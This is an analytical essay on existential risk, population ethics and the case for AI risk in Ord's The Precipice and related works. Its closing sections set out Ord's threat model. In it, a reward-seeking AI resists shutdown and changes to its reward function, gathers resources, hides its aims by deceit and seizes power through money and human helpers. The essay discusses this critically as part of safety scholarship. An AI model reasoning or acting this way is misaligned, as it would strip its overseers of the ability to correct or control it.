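# Humanity's long-term potential and the case for AI risk in The Precipice, The Most Important Century and What We Owe the Future

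## Existential risk and the value of the future before 2020

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other disaster that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects. During the Cold War, philosophers wrote about the existential risk from nuclear weapons, and they later added engineered diseases, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. Between 2020 and 2022, three widely read works argued that advanced AI could determine the whole future of civilization. They were *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord; *The Most Important Century* (2021), a series of blog posts by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell; and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book by William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher. All three authors think that the future could be vast, and that its size affects how much AI matters. That idea is older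 than their interest in AI, and it began with a thought experiment about nuclear war.

### Parfit's three outcomes

At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Everyone agrees that each outcome is worse than the one before, but people disagree about which difference is greater. Parfit thought most people would say the difference between peace and the first war. By number of deaths they are right, since the second war kills only a further 1% of the population, but Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

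Parfit's reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilization is only a few thousand years old. If 1% of people survive and their descendants rebuild, as Parfit assumes they would, almost all of civilized history is still to come, but if nobody survives, that future is lost too. He likened the possible history of civilization to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. The comparison is accurate, since ten thousand years out of a billion is equivalent to about 0.9 seconds of a day.

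Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest total happiness, would mourn the happiness that never came about. Others, who care little about total happiness but a great deal about science, art and progress towards a just world, would mourn the lost achievements, because the best of these probably lie ahead. Neither group's reason depends on space travel, since Parfit's comparison involves only ordinary human beings on Earth. McMahan (1986) also made an argument that doesn't depend on space travel. In the debate over nuclear deterrence, he argued that the usual question, whether it is better to be red or dead, left out perhaps the most important consideration, which was how a nuclear war would affect future generations.

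One objection is that distant lives count for less, just as economists discount future benefits by a fixed percentage a year. Parfit replied in an appendix that, at 5% a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years, which he found outrageous. (With yearly compounding the break-even number is nearer 300 million, but his objection still applies.) He did accept discounting for uncertainty, since a harm that will probably never happen deserves less worry, but the reason is its low probability rather than its distance in time.

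### Bostrom's definition

The standard definition comes from *Existential Risks* (2002) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford. Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Car theft, for example, is personal and endurable, while genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal, meaning a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

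The second half of that definition leaves open what the potential is for. In 2002 Bostrom's answer was posthumanity, a condition in which technology has carried people or their successors far beyond present human limits. He listed four kinds of existential disaster. In a "bang", intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly. In a "crunch", human life continues but can never develop into posthumanity. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only a very narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilization arises and then slowly loses nearly everything of value. By this classification, a planet whose people remained contented farmers for a billion years would have suffered an existential disaster, a crunch. This is good evidence that the field began with a posthuman vision.

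Bostrom, however, lists AI among the bangs. In his example of a "badly programmed superintelligence", someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. The harm to that person does not depend on one's view of posthumanity.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) stopped using the word "posthumanity" but kept much of the idea. He now measured lost potential against "technological maturity", roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly attain. By "humanity" he meant Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and he thought that permanently preventing the transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. He also said that an existential catastrophe does not have to be bad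 all things considered to meet the definition, although he expected most to be bad.

Émile Torres, a philosopher who later became a fierce critic of this literature, observed in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (2015) that writers more often use the term to mean only human extinction. The difference matters for AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, because a takeover might leave people alive.

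### What delay costs, and what failure costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, quantified humanity's potential. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, holds about ten trillion (10¹³) stars. He used existing estimates that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations a second from one star and that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. Multiplying the number of stars by the operations per star, then dividing by the operations per brain, gives about 10³⁸ simulated human minds that the supercluster could run at once. If each mind lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster forgoes 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Bostrom also calculated the loss without simulated minds. With ten billion biological people around each star, it is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

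This looks like a case for hurrying, and Bostrom admitted as much before drawing the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, while nobody could realistically bring settlement forward or push it back by more than some decades. If the prize lasts a billion years, an extra percentage point of probability of winning it is worth ten million years of the prize, so it is worth waiting that long to get it. Hence his maxim for utilitarians: "Minimize existential risk!" (Later writers often say "astronomical waste" when they mean the loss from never expanding at all, as the EA Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* points out. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Bostrom's phrase was about delay.)

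The case for a hugely valuable future depends little on settling space, if one accepts this style of reasoning. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom took Parfit's billion years, supposed that a billion people could live on Earth throughout, and got 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point would then save, on average, a hundred million lives. He also gave larger totals, 10³⁴ years of biological human life across the reachable universe and 10⁵⁴ years of simulated life, and remarked that one might argue from these that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk is better than saving a billion lives for certain. Torres has attacked him for this step. But anyone who distrusts multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff should also distrust the Earth-only version, which does the same with a smaller payoff. That version also assumes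 a civilization that survives its present dangers will last the full billion years.

### Does an unborn person lose anything?

Bostrom's calculations count a happy life that never begins as a loss. Whether it is a loss is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how many people there should be and how well off they should be. The online textbook chapter *Population Ethics* defines the total view as the claim that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains more total well-being. On this view, a hundred people at well-being level 10 are exactly as good as two hundred people at level 5. A well-known objection is that the view implies what Parfit named the repugnant conclusion: for any world full of splendid lives, there is a better world with a large enough population whose lives are all barely worth living. Some philosophers accept this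 conclusion, partly because every rival theory also has unappealing consequences.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. A couple who decide not to have a child, even one who would have been happy, make nothing worse, because their decision is worse for nobody. Looking back on his 1967 paper, the philosopher Jan Narveson describes his main point as being that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to making happy people.

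Such a view excludes more of the future from moral concern than one might expect. Large choices today, such as those about energy or war, change which couples meet and when they conceive, so after a few generations the population is made up of different people. Those people cannot complain that the choice left them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. Parfit called this the Non-Identity Problem. He was sure something was wrong with a reckless policy that causes catastrophes centuries later, but he admitted that he had not found the principle to explain it.

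Extinction would still be bad for the people who die in it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, describes a position on which extinction, other things equal, makes things neither better nor worse, and the important thing is to do the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. In practice, other things would be far from equal. In 2003, Bostrom calculated the loss from sudden extinction on a person-affecting view as about 40 years of life for each of six billion people. He put that in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, and concluded that reducing existential risk would, on this view, be a very important concern but not a completely dominating one.

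He then supposed there is a 1% chance that some people now alive will live long enough, through medical advances or a sudden leap in technology, to enjoy the settled universe themselves. Their possible gain could be so large that it far outweighs the 40 years. But they have to be alive to receive it, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk that they die of old age first. This gives the person-affecting utilitarian a serious reason to favor speed, whereas a total utilitarian always puts safety first.

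### Longtermism, weak and strong

MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017 and revised its definition several times. He gave his preferred wording in a comment on blogger Scott Alexander's *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022). Longtermism is the view that protecting future generations "should be a key moral priority of our time", and strong longtermism is the view that it should be *the* key priority. A longtermist might want a government to bury its nuclear waste so that it is still safe in ten thousand years, and to fund hospitals too. A strong longtermist would first compare possible budgets by their effects on the far future, and would consider hospitals only when choosing between budgets whose effects were about equally good. MacAskill wrote that *What We Owe the Future* defends the weaker claim, in which he had more confidence.

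### The test

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Torres say that people who worry about AI risk, like many of those who build AI, took their ideas from visions of a posthuman future among the stars. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) mainly criticizes the race to build artificial general intelligence, whose guiding ideas it traces to twentieth-century eugenics. Gebru had already made the charge against those who warn about AI, as People of Color in Tech reported in 2023, when the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. Defenders answer that the worry doesn't depend on such a vision. Alexander wrote that unaligned AI "might kill you and everyone you know", so the case for concern doesn't need to mention the year 30,000.

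Both sides could be right, because an argument's origin can differ from what it depends on. Bostrom's papers partly support the critics' account of where the arguments came from. Finding out what the arguments depend on requires examining their claims separately, and each argument about AI in the three works contains up to three claims.

- A likelihood claim is about what AI systems will be able to do and how likely they are to take control.
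- A badness claim is about why that would be bad, and for whom.
- A priority claim is that preventing it deserves money and effort ahead of other good causes.

People often assume that because extinction would be very bad, preventing it should come first. The EA Forum's *Ethics of existential risk* warns against this inference. A moral view on which extinction is about as bad as other great global problems may still not give priority to preventing it, because some of the other problems may be much easier to address.

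The test is whether each claim holds on three scales of stakes. Bostrom's figures show roughly how far apart the scales are.

| Scale | What is at stake | Rough size, from Bostrom's figures |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | The years that extinction would take from them | 240 billion years of life (six billion people, 40 years each) |
| Humanity continuing on Earth | A billion people at a time for a billion years | 10¹⁸ years of life |
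| The cosmic future | Settled galaxies, perhaps with simulated minds | 10³⁴ years of biological life, or 10⁵⁴ of simulated life |

A person-affecting view mostly limits its holder to the first row. The total view allows all three, but a holder who thinks space settlement is a fantasy will stop at the second, as will Parfit's lovers of art and science.

A claim about likelihood should hold at every scale, because the number of people who would have lived in the year 30,000 doesn't affect a machine's ability to seize power. But the likelihood affects how much the case for reducing a risk depends on the size of the future. Suppose a research project lowers the chance of everyone's death by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is worth 8,000 lives on average. On Bostrom's Earth-only figure, it is worth ten billion. Someone who thinks 8,000 lives is a good return on the money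 doesn't need the other two rows to justify funding the project. If the project is a thousand times less effective, or the danger a thousand times less likely, the first figure falls to eight lives, and the decision to fund it may well depend on counting people who do not exist yet.

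## The Precipice in 2020: what Ord says would be lost

Toby Ord's early career focused on people alive now. He worked on the ethics of global health, advised the World Health Organization, and founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to effective charities. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) writes that he was slow to turn to the future, which seemed much more abstract than present suffering. He changed his mind when he came to think that the risks to humanity's future were just as real and even more neglected.

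Ord calls the present period the Precipice. It began with the first atomic bomb, when humanity became able to destroy itself. He puts existential risk at about one in six for this century and doesn't think we can survive many centuries at that level, so he expects the period to last a few centuries at most.

### The definition

Ord defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". An existential catastrophe is the destruction itself. Ord later writes that losing our potential means getting stuck with a bad set of futures, which could happen in three ways. There could be no humans (extinction), humans without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilization that survives in a terrible form "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). In an interview with Andy Fitch about the book, he gave the examples of a disaster that ruins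 the environment so badly that the survivors' descendants remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that enslaves the whole world and that nobody can ever escape.

Ord's requirement that the loss be unrecoverable excludes most disasters, even ones as terrible as a new dark age. The nuclear war in Parfit's comparison, which kills 99% of people, would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilization, and Ord thinks they probably would. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europeans without bringing down European civilization, and separate peoples have invented civilization several times, so its appearance was no fluke. Ord also excludes threats to a single country or culture, and futures that humanity wastes through many small failures, with no decisive moment of loss.

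The definition covers some cases in which nobody suffers. If everyone freely chose not to have children, the last generation could live out their lives in comfort, but humanity's potential would still be lost. Ord mentioned a painless ending of this kind in the Future of Life Institute's podcast on *The Precipice* (2020). He added that almost every realistic catastrophe would be terrible for the people who lived through it.

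Ord uses "humanity" broadly too. He said in the same interview that *Homo sapiens* will probably change into something else unless people try hard to prevent it, and that he sometimes speaks of humanity "or our rightful heirs". He would count digital beings that replaced us as heirs if they could bring about one of the best futures open to us, but not successors whose existence had very little value. He kept this in the background of the book because he worried that readers would ask why they should care about a future that belongs to something else. Critics such as Gebru and Torres, who trace worries about AI to posthuman visions, have a point, since the potential Ord describes doesn't belong to our species alone. But Ord is less attached to transformation than Bostrom was. He mostly wants later generations to make the choice carefully, and he accepts that changing could be the catastrophic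 option.

### How large the future could be

Ord starts with the fossil record, in which a typical mammalian species lasts about a million years. Ours is about 200,000 years old. If a million years were an eighty-year life, humanity would now be sixteen, "just old enough to get ourselves in serious trouble". But unlike other mammals, we might learn to protect ourselves from natural disasters, and the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, perhaps a billion. That is enough time for trillions of human lives. In the podcast, he suggested that people could stay even longer by blocking about 1% of Earth's sunlight, and a little more as the sun brightens, until the sun burns out in about seven billion years.

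Looking beyond the Earth, Ord writes of "trillions of years, to explore billions of worlds". The Milky Way has more than a hundred billion stars, some of which will burn for trillions of years, and there are billions of other galaxies. Nobody yet knows how to settle another star system, but Ord knows of no fundamental obstacle, and he notes that only sixty-eight years separated the first powered flight from the launch of a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. He told the Future of Life Institute that settlers who could cross about seven light years at a time could spread from star to star through the whole galaxy. Each trip would take a great deal of energy, but a civilization that lasted millions of years could store it up over that time, so he thinks surviving that long is harder than reaching the nearest star. This argument supports the possibility of settlement, but people may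 not want to go.

In the closing chapter, Ord imagines our descendants settling galaxies and exploring "possible experiences and modes of thought beyond our present understanding", a passage quoted in The New York Review of Books. He argues that most people have had a few moments of joy or beauty so good that they would trade hundreds of typical moments for one more, and he sees no fundamental reason why such moments must be rare. There may also be kinds of experience that humans lack. Some animals see ultraviolet light or sense which way is north, and we have no idea what that is like. In the podcast he also discussed digital minds that could keep backup copies, speed through the boring parts of life, or split in two so that one copy could leave for the stars while the other stayed home. He added that we don't know whether any of that is possible.

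Much of what Ord hopes for depends more on how long humanity lasts than on whether it settles space. He wants an end to malaria, dementia, torture and racism, and he calls a world without agony or injustice "just a lower bound" on how good life could be. People could reach that lower bound, and go well past it, without leaving the Earth. Settling the galaxy would let vastly more people live such lives, for vastly longer, and might allow some kinds of life that could not exist here.

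### Five reasons to care

Ord offers five moral reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe. The most obvious, he says, is the harm to people alive at the time. If a nuclear winter or an engineered plague wiped out humanity this century, around seven billion people would die early, many in agony, and the dead would probably include the reader and everyone the reader loves. This reason doesn't depend on humanity having a long future, and someone who holds a person-affecting view can accept it in full. But it doesn't apply to a painless extinction in which people stop having children.

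Ord's main reason is the future, the one "that moves me the most", as he told the Future of Life Institute. He argues that people matter equally wherever they live, so they should matter equally whenever they live. If we avoid catastrophe, almost everyone who will ever live is still to come, along with most of the happiness, art, discoveries and just societies. Like Parfit, he refuses to discount lives simply for being later. He points out that even a 1% yearly discount would make an older brother's life more important than his younger brother's, though both are equally long and happy.

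This reason does depend on a long future, though a billion years on Earth would be enough. It also requires an answer to philosophers who deny that anyone loses by never being born. Ord replies that such views struggle to explain why we should avoid creating a terrible future, and that all but the least plausible of them still give us reason to protect later generations from an unrecoverable collapse. Since almost anything that could wipe out humanity could instead leave it in permanent ruin, he thinks the disagreement makes little practical difference. His reply works against someone who thinks it matters how well future people fare, whoever they turn out to be, but not against someone who fully accepts the implications of Parfit's Non-Identity Problem. The foragers born after a collapse would owe their existence to it, so if their lives were worth living, they would have no grounds to complain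 about it.

Ord draws a third reason from the past, borrowing Edmund Burke's idea of society as a partnership between the dead, the living and the unborn. About a hundred billion people came before us, and without what they passed down we could not make even a crude iron shovel. We can't return the benefit to them, so we should pass it on to future generations. If we failed, we would be the first of some 10,000 generations to do so, and Ord thinks this would make us the worst of them all. We would also lose every temple and every poem, abandon projects such as ending war, and give up any chance of repairing humanity's past wrongs. A conservative who has never thought about other galaxies could accept this argument, since it requires only that there be someone to inherit what we pass on.

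Ord also imagines humanity as a single person and finds it impatient and imprudent, like a sixteen-year-old who risks the next sixty years for the sake of this afternoon. (On that scale, a couple of election cycles last only hours.) He calls the qualities humanity lacks civilizational virtues. His argument partly depends on how long humanity's future could be. We call the teenager reckless because she has so much life ahead of her, and we would judge a dying woman who took the same gamble differently. But a million years on Earth is more than enough to make humanity's behavior look reckless.

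His last reason, "cosmic significance", is that humanity may be alone. The astronomers Martin Rees and Carl Sagan and the physicist Max Tegmark have argued that if there is no other intelligent life in the universe, our survival matters on a cosmic scale. We might be the only beings who can tell right from wrong, or the only part of the universe that can come to understand the whole. That rarity would make the Earth precious even if people never settled space. But the argument depends on our being alone, and nobody knows whether we are.

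Ord said in the podcast that readers don't have to accept all five reasons "by any means", including his main one, and that any one that works for them is enough to show why they should care. He was deliberately moving away from the older argument that even a tiny chance of extinction must take precedence because the future could hold 10³⁰ people. That argument had always felt to him "a bit like a trick", although he could not say which step was wrong.

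### Safety first, decisions later

The first of the three stages in Ord's plan for humanity is to reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". He says we need to *preserve* our potential by dealing with the dangers of the next few decades, and *protect* it by building institutions and habits that will deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. He compares preserving to putting out the latest fire, and protecting to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. The EA Forum post *What is existential security?* collects his main passages on the subject.

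A low risk isn't enough if it never falls. Suppose humanity got the risk down to 1% per century and held it there. On average, catastrophe would come after another 100 centuries, which is only 5% of the time our species has already survived. Now suppose instead that each century's risk is a tenth lower than the one before, so that it goes 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on. These risks add up to only 10% however many centuries pass, and the exact chance of surviving all of them is about 90.5%. Hence Ord's idea of a risk budget, a fixed total that all generations have to share. (As the post points out, a steady risk would also do if it were small enough. At one in 100 trillion per year, the total over a trillion years is only about 1%.)

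Ord gives some reasons to think humanity can reduce the risk over time, though others dispute them. A good institution can lower the risk in many later centuries as well as its own, and humanity may eventually run out of dangerous new technologies to invent.

Once people are safe, they can begin the Long Reflection, a public conversation about what to do with the future. Ord told Fitch it could last for centuries. People would have to decide, for example, how to govern many planets, whether all humans should keep certain qualities in common, and whether separate civilizations need a constitution that stops them from destroying one another. They would move to the third stage, achieving humanity's potential, only after this reflection. They would not need to hurry, because by Bostrom's reasoning about delay, waiting a few centuries would lose almost none of the value of a future that lasts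 for billions of years.

This order of stages is practical because people who disagree about the ideal future can still cooperate on the first one. They need only agree on which futures are clearly among the worst. How much of the first stage people support still depends on whose interests they count. Someone who cares only about people now alive has a strong reason to help reduce current risks, but little reason to pay for institutions whose benefits arrive in the year 3000.

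### Why should the living care, and how much?

Jim Holt reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in February 2021. He admired it but thought Ord hadn't answered why humanity's disappearance after our deaths should matter to us, or how much we should sacrifice to prevent it.

On the first question, Holt prefers the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's answer. Suppose you learned that a supernova would destroy the world a hundred years from now, long after your death. Scheffler thinks you would find this profoundly depressing, because much of what gives your life meaning depends on there being people after you. Looking for a cure for cancer or trying to build a fairer society would have less point. The living therefore have a self-interested reason to want humanity to continue. This reason is limited, since the sun's death in a few billion years doesn't make anyone's work pointless.

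Ord has more of an answer than Holt allows. Holt says that Ord's reasons are a mixture of happiness and "ideal goods" such as knowledge and beauty. That covers the argument from the future and perhaps the one from cosmic significance, but it leaves out the seven billion early deaths and the debt to the past. The argument from the debt to the past comes close to Scheffler's view, because both describe people as taking part in projects that no single generation can finish. But Scheffler appeals to what living people already want, while Ord treats continuing those projects as a duty, which may not move somebody who doesn't already feel it.

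Holt illustrates his second question with arithmetic. Let V be the value of one century of civilization, and suppose the risk stays at one in six per century. Humanity can then expect to last six centuries, so its future is worth 6V. If we permanently halved the risk, the future would be worth 12V. If we gave up every dangerous technology and lived on nuts and berries, leaving only the natural risk of about one in 10,000 per century, it would be worth 10,000V. Each improvement makes the next one more valuable. Permanently cutting the risk by one percentage point gains about 0.4V if we start from one in six, but 50V if we start from 2%. So the more we have sacrificed for safety, the more we seem obliged to sacrifice. Holt sees no stopping point short of bankruptcy, and fears that we would become "moral slaves" to the future. He also thinks this reasoning would draw concern away from climate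 change, which will do grave harm without killing everyone, and towards "notional threats" such as rogue AI.

Ord has a good reply to Holt's example of foragers living on nuts and berries. He wants to protect technology too, because without it humanity would eventually succumb to an asteroid or some other natural disaster, and would never reach the best lives it is capable of. The foragers can expect to last a million years, which is only a thousandth of the time that Ord thinks the Earth may remain habitable. Ord also says that trying to reduce the risk to zero might well backfire. He told Fitch that climate change matters as a direct threat to humanity's existence, but even more because the conflict and stress it causes would leave the world less able to handle other dangers.

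Ord doesn't, however, say where the sacrifices should stop. In the book he calls safeguarding humanity "a central priority of our time" but writes, "I am not saying that this is the only issue in the world." Consistent with that, he signed over the book's advance and royalties to charities that protect the long-term future, and kept giving from his own income to global health. His proposals are also inexpensive. He estimates that the world spends less than a hundredth as much on preventing technological self-destruction as it does on ice cream, and he suggests raising the amount to ice-cream levels. Holt agrees that this would be reasonable. They differ over what a world that has already spent a great deal on safety should do, a question Holt wants a principle to settle and Ord leaves to good sense. Good sense may be enough for now, but a reader who finds Holt's conclusion absurd still has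 to say which premise to give up, and Ord keeps both the equal importance of future people and the vastness of the future.

### What exactly is the potential?

Another objection concerns the word "potential" in the definition. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari points out that if humanity's potential is the set of all the futures still open to us, it includes futures full of war, genocide and mass suffering. Extinction would then be bad partly because it prevents those futures, which is an odd reason to regret it. She suggests that Ord could either count only the good futures as potential or say that extinction is bad because it stops us from fulfilling our *positive* potential.

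Ord had in effect made the first repair in his Future of Life Institute interview, where he described our potential as "the value of the best realistically realizable worlds available to us". This description excludes the genocides, since they are not among the best worlds. He leaves the question of which worlds are best to the Long Reflection.

Maheshwari has further doubts about comparing humanity to a young person with a life ahead of it. A human life has recognizable stages, but it is unclear how we would know that humanity had fulfilled its potential, or that it hadn't already. She cites the philosopher James Lenman, who doubts that history has a goal it would be tragic to miss. Whether this is humanity's childhood or its old age depends on whether it lasts another million years or ends tomorrow. She also questions whether humanity can be an agent with virtues and vices when it has no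 way of making decisions as a group, which is a problem for the argument from civilizational virtue. The argument from the future doesn't need the comparison, since Parfit could say that a billion more years of happiness, art and science would be worth having without assuming that humanity grows up as a person does.

A harder problem is that Ord has described the loss in two ways that can conflict. In the interview he said that an existential catastrophe destroys "almost all" of the value of the best worlds we could reach. In the book he describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a terrible world with little or no value. Imagine that people live happily on Earth for a billion years but can never leave. Their world isn't terrible, so it isn't a dystopia by the book's description. But if the best future we could reach includes a hundred billion settled stars, and if value grows with the number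 of good lives, then nearly all of the possible value has been lost, which is an existential catastrophe by the interview's standard.

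## The Precipice in 2020: the argument about AI, premise by premise

Ord's two descriptions of the loss come apart most easily in the case of AI, because he thinks a machine could take over the world and leave people alive in it. He ranks unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from ours, as the greatest existential risk of the coming century. His argument fills pages 137 to 149 of *The Precipice*, which a forum user later copied into a post titled *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. Ord doesn't number his steps, but there are six of them:

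1. Humans control their own future because of their mental abilities.
2. Researchers may build machines this century that surpass humans at almost everything.
3. Nobody knows how to give such a machine human values, either by writing them down or by having the machine learn them.
4. A machine that seeks reward would have reasons to keep itself running, gather resources and hide its aims.
5. If it were much more intelligent than we are, it would probably win.
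6. Humanity would then have lost control of its future for good, which could easily be an existential catastrophe.

The first five steps together make a claim about how likely the outcome is, so they don't depend on how long humanity's future could be. Ord needs the idea of humanity's potential only for the last step, which is about how bad that outcome would be.

### Why intelligence might mean control

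Ord argues that humans, unlike chimpanzees and blackbirds, have a say over what happens to their species because of their unique mental abilities. If researchers built a machine that surpassed us in almost every domain, we would no longer be the most intelligent things on Earth. Without a very good plan, he argues, we should expect to stop being the most powerful too.

Intelligence may not be the right explanation for why humans are in charge. People 50,000 years ago were probably about as clever as we are, but they didn't control much. Since then, people have built up more knowledge, and more of them can work together to use it. Ord partly acknowledges this in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), where he says the abilities that put us in charge include communicating, learning and working in teams, both within and between generations.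 On this account, a single clever machine might be as powerless as a single clever hunter-gatherer. But software can copy itself, and Ord imagines millions or billions of copies working together, which would have numbers as well as intelligence.

Ord's evidence that somebody might build such a machine was the progress of deep learning, in which large artificial neural networks learn from data. In 2017 AlphaZero, a system made by the company DeepMind, learned chess from scratch and reached grandmaster level in four hours. The same algorithm learned Go and far surpassed the best human players within eight hours. Two years earlier, researchers had designed an algorithm that learned dozens of Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. Ord was most impressed that a single algorithm could master very different games. In hindsight he thinks this generality was limited. In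 2025 he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that AlphaZero could play three games but none that involved chance or hidden cards.

### Values and rewards

To explain why a machine might turn against us, Ord starts with reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system tries things out and receives a reward when it does well. The reward function is the rule that determines what earns reward. Designers can write this rule themselves, for example by rewarding a game-playing system whenever it scores points. The system can also infer the rule by watching an expert. A system that watched someone fly a drone might work out that it should reach the destination without going too close to obstacles.

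Ord argues that neither method will capture human values any time soon. Our values are too complex and subtle to write down, and researchers are not close to inferring all of them from our behavior. People also disagree, change their minds, and are often unsure what they value. Any early attempt would therefore produce a flawed copy that lacks important parts. The flaws might do little harm in a weak system, but they would matter more as the system gained power to change the world.

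Ord illustrates the danger with two works of fiction. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, people live comfortable but shallow lives, and in Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, robots protect people so thoroughly that nothing worthwhile is left for them to do. Ord fears that misaligned machines would build worlds like these and make them permanent. The idea of humanity's potential already appears here, since most of Huxley's characters are alive and content, and their world is bad because of what it lacks. Ord calls even such an outcome "something of a best-case scenario", because it assumes that the developers are trying to give the machine human values, and some will care more about winning wars or making money.

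A misbehaving machine may resist being switched off. Suppose a robot gets a point for every pair of Lego bricks it connects, and expects to earn another 1,000 points today. It would lose those points if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to stop them even if it has no fear or will to live. It also has a reason to stop its owner from changing its reward function. If the owner started rewarding it for tidying up, it would connect fewer bricks and score lower by its current standard. Money, computers and human helpers would let it connect more. Staying on, keeping its reward function and gaining resources are instrumental goals, which are useful for almost any final goal. Since people would try to interfere with all of them, a sufficiently intelligent machine would hide these goals until it was too late for anyone to resist.

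Skeptics joke that this machine is smart enough to take over the world but too stupid to realize that nobody wants it to. Ord replies that the machine would realize this, and would turn to deceit because of it. Researchers don't know how to build a system that would respond by changing its goals to match ours instead.

A better objection is that training may not produce a machine of this kind. A robot whose goals extended only ten minutes ahead would gain little from a plan to take over the world. And although trainers use reward to shape a system, the finished system may have goals other than reward, or habits that hardly amount to goals. Ord accordingly claims only that sufficiently intelligent agents "in the existing paradigm" would try to deceive and overpower us, and he hopes researchers will either solve the problem or find a kind of AI that doesn't have it.

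### Taking control

Ord thinks a machine could take over without robots, and that Hollywood has encouraged the opposite belief. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan gained power by using words to convince millions of people to fight for them. Ord imagines a system that first makes itself very hard to shut down, then acquires money and human helpers, and finally uses these to gain decisive power over the world. Human criminals have already managed the early stages, but he admits that the last is "more speculative". He offers the story as a lower bound on what is possible, since a machine smarter than us would probably find methods we can't foresee.

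The dictators are weaker evidence than Ord suggests. Among the facts that Wiblin and colleagues took from his book are that the Soviet Union covered 16% of the world's land, and that the Mongol Empire at its height had about 25% of the world's population. Those are enormous shares, but nobody has ever taken control of the whole world, and every dictator eventually dies. Ord answers that a machine could survive indefinitely through backups and could turn captured money or computers directly into more copies of itself. These are good reasons to think a machine could go further than Stalin, but no precedent shows how much further. Ord's other example is humanity, which grew from fewer than a million individuals to dominate the planet. That took many thousands of years, however, and the other species couldn't see it coming or organize against it. (Karnofsky later argued that machines wouldn't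 even need to be smarter than people if there were enough of them.)

Ord mentions two other dangers. People might gradually hand over power to AI systems without a decisive struggle, or somebody might deliberately misuse a very powerful system. He concentrates on a machine seizing control because he finds that the most plausible existential risk from AI, though he notes that experts disagree.

Ord considers the objection that researchers won't build such a machine if it is so dangerous. He notes that this objection gets stronger as more of them accept that the danger is real. He replies that even if most hold back, the few who don't believe in the danger can still go ahead. Others may believe in it and go ahead anyway, since someone who expects to get most of the benefits might accept a 10% risk of catastrophe, even though most of the harm would fall on everyone else. A government could stop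 its own researchers, but no government has authority over all states, and each state may fear that its rivals will take the benefits if it slows down.

### A takeover that people survive

Ord writes that an AI takeover "needn't involve the extinction of humanity" but "could easily be an existential catastrophe nonetheless", because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. That future would depend on how a small number of people had set up the AI. With luck, it might be good or at least decent, but it might just as easily be deeply flawed in ways nobody could ever change.

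The same argument therefore leads to two very different outcomes, which have different costs on each scale of stakes.

| Scale | If everyone dies | If people survive in tolerable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | The rest of their lives | Their say in how the world is run |
| Humanity continuing on Earth | Up to a billion years of human life | The difference between life under the machine and the life people would have made for themselves |
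| The cosmic future | Everything humanity could have done in space | Possibly almost all of it, if the machine keeps people on Earth or uses the stars for something worthless |

Extinction is terrible in every row, but the other outcome is harder to judge. A machine might house, feed and protect everyone and let them live more or less as they like, but make all the important decisions and be impossible to remove. Many people alive today would hate this, just as they would hate a kindly dictator. They would have lost self-government, which is bad whether or not humanity has a long future. But a person with cancer might accept such a machine in exchange for a cure, so it isn't obviously among the worst things that could happen.

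To show that it is, Ord has to appeal to what humanity could otherwise have achieved. A machine that gave people a good life but kept them on Earth would deprive them of little by the standards of the second row and nearly everything by those of the third. Someone with a person-affecting view will not accept either comparison as a reason for alarm, because the generations born after the takeover, like the foragers born after a collapse, would not otherwise have existed.

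Ord doesn't say how likely each outcome is. He explains why a machine would seek power and how it might get it, but he doesn't argue that it would then kill the people it defeated. His discussion of instrumental goals could support such an argument, since people use resources that the machine might use, and they could try to regain control. A reader who cares only about people now alive needs that further premise to treat Ord's estimate of the risk as a chance of dying.

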